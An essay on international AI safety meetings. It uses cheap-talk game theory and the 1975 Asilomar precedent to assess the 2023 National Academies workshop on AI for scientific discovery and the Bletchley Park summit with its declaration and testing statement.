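# International meetings on AI safety and science: what they agree on and what follows

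## What a meeting can and cannot settle

International meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) bring governments, companies and scientists together to seek agreement on what advanced AI can do, what harm it may cause and what to do about it. They have become frequent since 2023. The best known are a series of government-led AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with another due in Geneva in June 2027. The US National Academies, the government of Singapore and the United Nations have run others. None of these meetings can make law, so their effect depends on what the participants do afterwards.

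A convening is a meeting on a particular question, whether or not it can bind the participants. It is multistakeholder if companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. Governments often close a summit by endorsing a declaration, a text that puts no legal duties on them. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was the first on the safety of advanced AI. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that is not in itself legally enforceable.

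Many of these promises concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company's safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It usually sets risk thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks (several have since changed their names). In a scientific assessment, experts tell governments what the evidence shows and where they themselves disagree. A technical standard, which summits have seldom produced, is a document specific enough that two parties following it do or measure the same thing.

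In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the first two summits with the declaration, companies' commitments to adopt safety frameworks, an international scientific report, and the founding of safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They know the summits well, but they also have a stake in them, because past organisers joined the workshop behind the memo and one of its thirty authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the scientific report. Their list mixes very different kinds of results.

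### Facts, principles, actions and measurements

People at a meeting may agree on a fact, a principle, an action or a measurement, and agreeing on one does not mean they agree on the others. Training compute, for example, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One factual claim is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A related principle is that the most capable models deserve closer oversight, and few delegates at a summit would object to it. A developer who promises to bring in outside testers once a model passes a compute threshold has agreed to an action. The measurement is the threshold and the rule for counting compute towards it.

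There is less agreement about which models to regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties and similar agreements and found compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to add the compute used for later improvements and for running the model. Two governments could therefore endorse the same sentence about "highly capable models" and then regulate different models.

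Tests of what a model can do are even harder to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test question can shift a model's score a good deal, and that as of early 2025 nobody knew how to build evaluations that were valid, reliable and comprehensive. The British safety institute had warned that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Ministers can't solve that problem by voting at a meeting. Standards bodies, which vote on successive drafts, also need a method that works before they can draft a useful standard.

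### Why an unenforceable promise sometimes holds

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Most of what delegates tell each other at a summit is close to cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that what such talk achieves depends on how far the parties' interests align. They reject both the view that it is worthless because nobody has a reason to be truthful and the view that people who can talk will always reach an efficient result. Two small games show how the alignment of interests matters.

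In the format game, two regulators must each choose a format for safety tests, A or B. Regulator 1 prefers A and Regulator 2 prefers B, but both would rather match than differ, because they can't compare their results if the formats differ. Each cell gives Regulator 1's payoff and then Regulator 2's.

| | Regulator 2 picks A | Regulator 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator 1 picks A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
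| **Regulator 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the two regulators announce A. Regulator 2 would have preferred B, but its payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it abandoned A alone. Regulator 1's would fall from 2 to 0 if it did the same. Neither gains by leaving alone, so the agreement is what game theorists call an equilibrium, and it doesn't need a court to enforce it.

Before they talk, the regulators have no way to choose between A and B. If they choose separately, in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. They then match only four times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, less than either would get by giving in. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed what happens when such players first announce their intentions simultaneously, and named the choice of compatibility standards as one application. With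 the payoffs above, if the players honour any pair of announcements that match, one round of announcements raises each player's expected payoff to 14/15 and a second raises it to 254/255. Further rounds bring it closer to 1, but never to the 1.5 that each could expect from tossing a coin and abiding by the result. Farrell concludes that even a little conflict over which standard to adopt keeps talk from coordinating the parties completely.

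Letting only one side speak works better than letting both speak. The economist Charness notes that a one-way signal should settle a game with these payoffs, and that the outcome then depends on who sends it. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in laboratory experiments that one-way messages were the most effective. There was more conflict when both players sent messages, though three rounds of messages worked better than one. So a host or chair who presents the first draft can really help in a situation like this, and will probably get the format they prefer.

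The release game looks similar but works quite differently. Two developers each have a new model and must either delay release to finish safety work or release at once.

| | Developer 2 waits | Developer 2 releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather see everyone wait than everyone release. But releasing is better for each by 1 whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. An announcement to wait therefore fails unless breaking it carries a penalty greater than 1, which would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. The announcement is also uninformative, because each developer wants the other to wait regardless of its own plans and so would say "we will wait" in any case. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication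 via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) gives the general rule from Farrell's theory that players believe a precise suggestion about what everyone should do only if it is an equilibrium. "Both pick A" meets this condition, unlike "both wait".

Repetition can supply the missing penalty for a breach. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each responds to a breach by releasing all its later models immediately. A breach gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so a developer does at least as well by waiting if it values the next round at a third or more of the present one. This is the best theoretical case for holding summits regularly, and Velasco and colleagues make a practical version of it when they argue that the regular schedule keeps participants accountable. The argument requires that others can see a breach. They would easily notice a release but could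 easily miss a safety test that a developer quietly shortened. The argument also requires the contest to continue after a breach, so it does not apply to a developer that expects one release to decide the race.

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) makes the same distinction for international standards in general. Some standards problems are like the format game, because a standard is more useful the more people use it. Others are like the release game (the prisoner's dilemma), because each party is tempted to push harms such as pollution on to the rest. The paper argues that the two kinds call for different arrangements among private bodies, states and international organisations. A case can change from one kind to the other. If a lenient test format draws AI companies to the country that adopts it, the two regulators are no longer only trying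 to agree on a format.

People keep their word more often than this theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin concede. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, a laboratory study of three simple games, found that cheap talk raised both cooperation and coordination, by amounts that varied with the game. It is unclear how far this carries over to summits. As Crawford explains, experimenters usually pair strangers anonymously and keep them from meeting face to face, which removes most of what a summit offers. But some summit participants answer to shareholders, which may give them reasons to break their word that students in a laboratory don't have.

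Theory also helps explain why declarations are so vague. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who wants an employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. The employer cannot trust an exact figure, since she would exaggerate it. A broad claim can be credible, because claiming the next category up would put her in a job she could not do. The more she wants to exaggerate, the fewer and broader the credible categories become. A government or company describing its own safety practices is in a similar position. The comparison is loose, since the model has one speaker and one listener, while a declaration has dozens of co-authors. Still, broad claims may sometimes be the only ones the parties can credibly make to each other.

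### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have faced a similar situation before with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, for fear that altered microbes might escape and cause disease. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. According to the *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA* (1976), 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers.

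The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) includes all four kinds of agreement. On the facts, the participants agreed mainly that they did not know how large the risks were. On principle, they agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment, starting strict and loosening as knowledge improved. On actions, they agreed that most work could resume with safeguards but some experiments had to wait, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. They also described four levels of containment in terms that an inspector could check. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, negative air pressure and showers at the exit. The organisers described their assignment of experiments to these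 levels as interim, and urged scientists to use the statement as a guide until national codes existed.

The participants at Asilomar agreed less than their statement suggests. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the organisers wrote the draft overnight, after a session in which lawyers had explained to the scientists how they might be sued. The next morning, one sentence won overwhelming support: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." There was less agreement on the details. When Berg called the final vote, as the lunch bell rang, the geneticist Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen. About four people voted against it, including Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

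The Asilomar statement got its force from NIH, whose new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. To write detailed rules, the committee worked through competing drafts, received many letters, most of them complaining that the rules were too lax, and in December 1975 voted item by item on three versions. On 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, NIH (1976) issued guidelines stricter than the conference had proposed and made them binding on its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines were a full technical standard. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) describes their four grades of laboratory, three grades of weakened microbe, and required combination for each type of experiment.

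In terms of the release game, a laboratory that broke the rules could now lose its grant, and for most academic biologists that loss far outweighed anything they could gain by going first. The voluntary pause had lasted about seven months without any such penalty, in a small field whose members judged one another's grant applications. It might not have lasted much longer, since Watson, who had signed the letter asking for it, was calling for its end at Asilomar.

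The guidelines bound only recipients of federal research money. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that they first covered only research NIH supported, and that other federal agencies later agreed to require them of the scientists they funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of them meant to cover industry, but according to Talbot none reached the floor of either house. Companies could comply voluntarily, and many did. NIH (2002) was still reminding institutions that if they took any of its money for such research, even their privately funded projects had to follow the rules. Most developers of frontier AI are companies that do not depend on research grants, so a government that wanted to do what NIH did would need some other way to make them comply.

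### Three questions for every case

To test a claim about what a meeting achieved, one has to ask what the meeting produced, what behaviour changed, and what would have happened anyway. The claim that Asilomar gave the world its rules for genetic engineering needs the same test.

For Asilomar, the first two questions have fairly clear answers. The meeting produced a text, and participants went home to explain new restrictions to their staff and argue for the secure laboratories their work now required. On the third, the dates in the *Chronology of Major Events* weaken the case for the conference. NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the meeting, and drafting guidelines was already one of the committee's tasks. In January 1975 a British working party had told Parliament that proper containment could control the hazards. Some set of rules was therefore likely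 even without the meeting, and the Berg letter is a more likely cause, since it had asked for both the committee and the conference.

The conference probably brought the rules about sooner and changed their content. It gave NIH something to apply the next day. Talbot also credits it with the idea of biological containment, the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson says the idea was not completely new, but that the biologist Sydney Brenner's enthusiasm for it at Asilomar set others to work on it, including one group that worked through the night. Fredrickson ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, so he is partly judging his own work.

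Evidence of what would have happened without a meeting usually comes from plans that existed beforehand and the conduct of people who never attended. It seldom shows more than what was likely. A safety institute that opens soon after a summit may exist because of the summit, or the host may already have planned it and saved the announcement for the event.

The AI meetings and processes to which these questions apply are listed here by date, with Asilomar for comparison.

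| Date | Meeting or process | Convener |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | US National Academy of Sciences |
| October 2023 | Workshop on AI for scientific discovery | US National Academies |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Expert panel, with British government support |
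| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India |
| April 2025 | Conference behind the Singapore Consensus | Singapore |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, with a new scientific panel | United Nations |
| June 2027 (due) | Next summit in the series, Geneva | Switzerland |

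## The National Academies workshop on AI for scientific discovery, 2023

The US National Academy of Sciences, which had convened the Asilomar conference, is one of three private academies that advise the United States on science under a charter from Congress. On 12 and 13 October 2023, about three weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, the academies held a public workshop in Washington on whether AI could do scientific research by itself. The National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), the published proceedings, lists three goals for the workshop: to explore the future of AI as an autonomous researcher, to build international collaboration among AI experts, and to show researchers where they might find funding. The original agenda, the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2023), named only the first as the goal, though in it the organisers also promised to be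 "inclusive to the global community".

The National Academies list 26 speakers in eight sessions. The first day covered what an AI scientist should be able to do, what AI had contributed so far, its technical limits, the ethical and legal issues it raised, and laboratory automation. The second day covered grand challenges, first steps towards them, and funding. Five speakers came from institutions outside the United States: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony in Japan, Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Aisha Walcott-Bryant of Google Research in Kenya, and Patrick Rose of SPRIN-D, the German government's innovation agency. None came from a Chinese institution, and all six members of the planning committee worked in the United States. The US Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the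 workshop, and each had an employee among the speakers.

### Proceedings and consensus studies

The workshop was not meant to reach a global consensus, and the Academies' rules would not have allowed it to announce one. Robert Pool, the rapporteur, wrote the proceedings as a factual summary of the meeting. The planning committee only planned and convened the workshop. The opinions in the proceedings belong to the individual speakers, and neither the other participants nor the Academies endorse them. In their guidelines, the National Academies ask reviewers to check whether proceedings attribute every view to a named participant and to point out any statement that readers might mistake for a consensus.

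When the National Academies want an agreed answer, they run a consensus study. *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), requested by the US Department of Energy, is a good comparison for the workshop because its subject is closely related. Foundation models are large models that users can adapt to many tasks. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* gives the general rules for reviewing consensus studies.

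| Step | Workshop, 2023 | Consensus study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Organisers set broad goals and session topics | Academies and sponsor write a statement of task with specific questions |
| People | Six planners and 26 speakers | Academies appoint a committee of 11 |
| Meetings | Two days of public talks and discussion | Committee hears outside experts at four meetings, then deliberates |
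| Text | Rapporteur summarises what people said | Committee writes conclusions and recommendations |
| Review | Outside readers check accuracy and attribution | Experts unknown to the committee check that the evidence supports the conclusions |
| Whose view it is | Each speaker's own | The committee's, issued as a product of the Academies |

The public can also object to the membership of many study committees. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, appointments to committees under the federal advisory law are provisional at first, with 20 days for comments. Workshop speakers don't need this safeguard because they answer only for themselves. Review differs too. Two of the five reviewers of the workshop proceedings, the chair Bradley Malin and Walcott-Bryant, had taken part in the workshop. They could therefore judge well whether the summary was accurate, but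 using participants as reviewers would have been a poor way to test a set of agreed conclusions.

The longer procedure lets the Academies make recommendations. The 2025 study, announced under the title *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused With Traditional Computational Methods*, advises a specific agency that has the power to follow the advice. But the advice comes from 11 experts chosen by an American institution, so it is far from an international agreement. A workshop is quicker and can leave disagreements unresolved. It can introduce potential collaborators, identify problems that several fields share, and record forecasts with a name and a date so that others can check them later.

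### What the speakers disagreed about

Speakers differed on the first goal. Kitano presented the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems by 2050 that can independently make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, expected AI mostly to assist human scientists.

Anthony Bak of the software company Palantir argued that AI models do not understand what they work on. According to the National Academies' account of the talk, Bak's first example was an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus but can fail once someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. Bak reasoned that a model with the concept of a school bus would not fail this way. The second example was a language model that could state the rule for multiplying two five-digit numbers but could not follow it accurately. Scientists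 need understanding to form hypotheses and design experiments, so Bak called its absence in AI models a grand challenge and did not expect an easy solution.

Both examples are failures of performance, which may not show a lack of understanding. People who understand long multiplication also make mistakes in it. If a later model stops making such mistakes, it may have come to understand the rule or only have become more reliable, and Bak's test can't distinguish between the two. Krenn made the related point in an earlier session that researchers first need to be clear about what understanding means in humans.

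Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at the California Institute of Technology, was more concerned with which parts of research a machine could take over. He described science as a loop in which researchers use data to learn about a model, use the model to design an experiment, and get new data from the experiment. Data and models differ greatly between sciences, but learning from data and designing experiments are much more alike across fields, so general AI tools could be useful for those two steps. In climate science, Schneider thought AI could help connect models with observations they don't currently use. But the observations are noisy and incomplete. Some models are also hard or impossible to differentiate, which is an obstacle because training an AI system usually involves calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error.

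Closing the loop also requires laboratory equipment that a computer can run. Benji Maruyama of the Air Force Research Laboratory had built a robot that ran about 100 experiments a day on growing carbon nanotubes. According to the National Academies, he complained that he had no suitable software "to make our machines talk to one another", and listed open questions such as which metadata to collect and how to represent an experimental process. This is close to the format game, because laboratories would gain from a common format even if it was not their favourite. The workshop drew attention to the problem, but nobody there was responsible for choosing a format.

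The two speakers who worked in Africa had other priorities. Walcott-Bryant's were controlling malaria and other diseases, forecasting floods, and ending food insecurity. Walcott-Bryant's group had treated the choice of malaria policy as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know what each machine pays has to divide plays between trying new machines and going back to the best one so far. An algorithm can search a large set of malaria policies in the same way for those with the most benefit for their cost. Marivate described how African researchers were working together on language models for the continent's many languages, and said of the wider effort, "No one is coming to save us." None of this work depends on an autonomous AI scientist, the theme the American organisers had chosen.

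The funders' panel addressed the third goal by describing existing programmes and plans. Susan Gregurick of NIH described projects to build datasets for machine learning and to bring in researchers from underrepresented groups. Andrey Kanaev of NSF described its 25 AI research institutes and plans for a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared supply of computing, data and software that he traced to a 2020 law. Rose said that SPRIN-D was looking for proposals to create AI scientists and was also considering AI engineers, lawyers and doctors. Mark Greaves of AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Futures, said that AI safety needed more attention. The proceedings record no new funding pledges. If any of these programmes grew afterwards, that would be weak evidence of the workshop's influence, since the funders were already running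 or planning them before the workshop.

### The eighth-grade science exam

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle explained how a shared test can organise a field. In 2015 AI2 offered a first prize of $50,000 for the program that did best on multiple-choice science questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Clark told the workshop that 170 teams had made more than 600 entries and that none had scored above 60 per cent. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part in the model-building phase, 170 submitted a final model, and the best scored 59.31 per cent.

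AI2 worked hard to make the scores comparable. Every team got the same 2,500 questions for training. The final test had 21,298 questions, but only 2,583 were real. The rest were computer-generated decoys, which made it impractical to cheat by answering the real ones by hand. Teams also had to show AI2 their code. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and AI2's own simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 per cent.

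The winning program scored 59.31 per cent, mostly by looking things up. The winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that searching textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia could alone reach 55 per cent. Clues in the form of the questions, such as the length of the answers, supplied most of the rest. All three prize-winners thought that a program would need deeper reasoning about science to reach 80 per cent.

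AI2's system, Aristo, passed that mark within four years. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports a score of 91.6 per cent on New York State's eighth-grade exam, leaving out questions with diagrams or written answers. The improvement came mainly from BERT and RoBERTa, language models that other groups had trained on large amounts of general text. Clark and colleagues also tested whether Aristo was exploiting flaws in the exam. A version given only the answer options scored 38 per cent across all their test sets. When they added four wrong answers to each question, picked to fool the system, scores fell by about 10 per cent. By October 2023 Clark considered the original test largely solved.

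How much of this progress the competition caused is less clear. It drew in hundreds of teams, and Clark credits it with putting scientific reasoning on the research agenda. But AI2 had started Aristo in 2014, before the competition, and the people who built BERT and RoBERTa were working on language in general and would probably have done so without a science exam. The exam more certainly helped everyone see the advance, although the two famous scores come from different tests. AI2 had licensed the competition questions from private companies, whereas the 91.6 per cent is for New York's questions. However, Clark and colleagues also chart Aristo's own progress on the New York questions.

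*The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2014 position paper, objected to the whole idea before the competition began. It pointed out that exams written for people leave out whatever is obvious to people, so a program might pass without knowing things that any pupil can be assumed to know. Clark and colleagues accept part of this objection and do not claim that Aristo answers questions as a person would.

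AI2 got hundreds of teams to use one measure without negotiating it with any of them. It wrote the test and provided the money, and teams accepted the terms by entering. This resembles the one-way message that worked best in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. It also helped that a team that did badly lost only its effort. A company has more reason to argue over the wording of a safety test if a bad result could delay its product.

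For the next challenge, Clark recommended automatic scoring, several passing levels, and plenty of time to prepare and compete. Clark proposed two options. The first would hide invented papers in a large scientific literature and test whether a system could find, for example, the one that contradicts the prevailing view. The second would place an AI agent in a simulated world where it has to make discoveries, such as why the researchers who live there keep falling ill. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory preferred to issue a new test and reward whichever system scored highest within a week, because speed of development matters in industry.

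### Claims that events have overtaken

*National Academies Workshop on AI and Scientific Discovery* (Lynch, 2023) praised the talks as "delightfully skeptical". Some of that scepticism now looks wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the AI models of the time could not be expected to make discoveries that rely on inference, and that expecting generative AI to invent new science was unrealistic. Chitra Sivanandam, co-founder of the AI company Rohirrim, advised against relying on AI to validate mathematics.

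On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further checks, which also found no errors and also cover a more general version of the hypothesis.

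This proof contradicts Marcus's view that generative AI would not invent new science, at least for mathematics. Bak's multiplication example also no longer looks like evidence of a lasting limit, since a formal proof consists of following rules. Sivanandam's advice has held up better than it first seems to, because proof checkers, not language models, validated the proof. Kambhampati had suggested a similar division of labour in 2023, in which language models produce many candidate plans and a separate planning program picks out the good ones. Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. The roboticist Hod Lipson told the workshop that physical experiments were the bottleneck for AI in science, and a mathematical proof gives no reason to doubt that.

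The National Academies report that Krenn's group interviewed more than 50 scientists and found no case in which an AI had reached a new scientific understanding by itself and passed it on to people. Alpöge's proof comes close, but explaining it to people took longer than checking it, so mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they had a full account of why in their own terms. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it did not prove.

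### What followed

The Academies published the proceedings in April 2024 (Price, 2024) and presented them in Washington on 13 May. The speakers included Anicia Peters, head of Namibia's research commission, and Alistair Nolan of the OECD. The Academies wrote in the programme that they hoped the panels would suggest steps towards "a roadmap for global collaboration" (National Academies, 2024). The project's page lists the work as completed and features only the proceedings, with no roadmap. Broader agreement on research came from other meetings. One in Singapore in 2025 produced priorities for AI safety research, and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 included a science pillar.

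The Academies' later work on the subject is hard to credit to the workshop. In the introduction to the 2025 study of foundation models, the committee names the Department of Energy offices that supported the study and helped write its questions, but doesn't mention the workshop. The committee also called it imperative to maintain American leadership in AI and warned of competition from China, whereas the workshop was meant to build international collaboration.

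## The UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It wanted governments to endorse a single text on the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the National Academies had let their speakers disagree in public. It also wanted companies to let governments test new models before release.

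Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the hurry to members of Parliament a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he put the rumoured cost of training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, at about $60 million. He said companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending had so far produced more capable models, he said, but nobody could predict what a new model would be able to do. He added that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

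This is why Britain chose frontier AI as the subject. The government published five objectives on 4 September. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, joint research on testing and standards, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. Clifford described safety as two problems: what powerful systems can do and who gets to use them, and whether they do what their users intend. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether biased decisions by an AI system also counted, and Clifford said they did.

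The meeting was small and expensive. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) counts about 150 representatives over the two days. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, put the number at just over a hundred and called the event "more a conference than a summit". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the summit cost the department £27.7 million, or about £185,000 for each of the 150 representatives. That is more than a quarter of the £100 million the government set aside for its own AI safety team for that financial year and the next.

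### The invitation to China

Before the summit, people argued most about whether China should attend. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, summarises both sides of the argument from a small expert workshop held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7 group of rich democracies would leave it out. They argued that China could endanger everyone else if it ignored safety, that controls on chip exports would only delay it, and that it would accept rules more readily if it had helped write them. One participant objected that China's presence could make the summit less productive, because other states might lose enthusiasm and delegates might avoid some subjects in front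 of Chinese officials.

The dispute soon became public. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that the former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw the invitation and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Two days before the summit, it was still unclear whether China would attend. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips on 17 October, and a day later President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

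China attended, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Wu defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop AI. One analyst, Bill Drexel, took the latter as a reference to the chip controls and thought real cooperation with the United States unlikely. Robert Trager of Oxford University disagreed, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 while on bad terms. But the nuclear treaty came with inspections and put real limits on most of its members. China gave up nothing at Bletchley, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if an agreement required concessions.

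### What the Declaration says and leaves open

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them. New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers two groups of risks. The first group contains the familiar risks of AI in housing, jobs, health care and justice, including bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. The second comes from frontier AI and includes deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".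 The declaration does not mention military AI or human extinction.

The undertakings are much weaker than the warnings. The governments resolved to cooperate to identify and understand frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate". Each would develop its own policies according to the risk, and together they would support a network of research on frontier AI safety and continue a global dialogue. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The only date they gave was in the closing sentence, where they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the text, five of them in "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which let each government decide whether an undertaking applies to it.

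Clifford told the committee that this was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which had been disputed before the talks. The definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. The meaning of "today's" is unclear. If it refers to November 2023, almost every leading model released since then counts as frontier AI. If it moves with time, a dangerous model drops out once its rivals overtake it. The governments also did not say which tests would show that one model matched another, or who would run them.

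Clifford said that negotiators had to keep the text "relatively high-level", and named some questions that the summit had left unsettled. One was whether developers should release powerful models openly, for anyone to download and change. Supporters value the transparency and don't want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents point out that nobody can recall a model once it is released. The Declaration doesn't mention the subject. Delegates also disagreed about how much of AI's harm to society counted as a safety problem, and about what countries that only use AI could expect from the few that make it. In the terms used for Asilomar, the governments agreed on some facts and principles and very little action, but not on any measurement.

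### A wide first day and a narrower second

The organisers dealt with the objections to China's attendance partly through the timetable. The first day was open to all participants, with roundtables on the kinds of risk and on what companies, governments and scientists should do about them. The second day had two meetings. The technology secretary chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, and its main result was an agreement to commission a scientific assessment under Yoshua Bengio. Sunak chaired the other, on security and model testing, for a smaller group of invited governments and companies that did not include China.

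Some press reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford denied this to the committee, saying that the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries only. One reason was jurisdiction, since Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets. The other was that the tests would be intrusive and touch on national security, so Britain wanted to discuss them only with countries it already worked with on security.

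The second reason is more convincing than the first. The smaller meeting included Mistral AI, a French developer that Clifford said they had invited partly because it released its models openly. People in China can download such a model even if Mistral has no customers there. The arrangement probably did make frank discussion easier, and Garfinkel and Heim had reported that side meetings could ease the concerns about inviting China. But it also left China out of the summit's most concrete agreement. That was a real drawback if the workshop participants were right that China would more readily accept rules it had helped to write.

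### The testing statement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, records what the smaller group agreed. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants agreed that it was critical to assess the risks of new models before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models "developed within their countries". They planned to share results where they safely could, and to develop shared standards "in due course".

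Clifford gave two reasons why companies should not do all the testing themselves. They lack the secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst misuse, and they are under pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but each month spent testing its next model would be a month without customers for that model.

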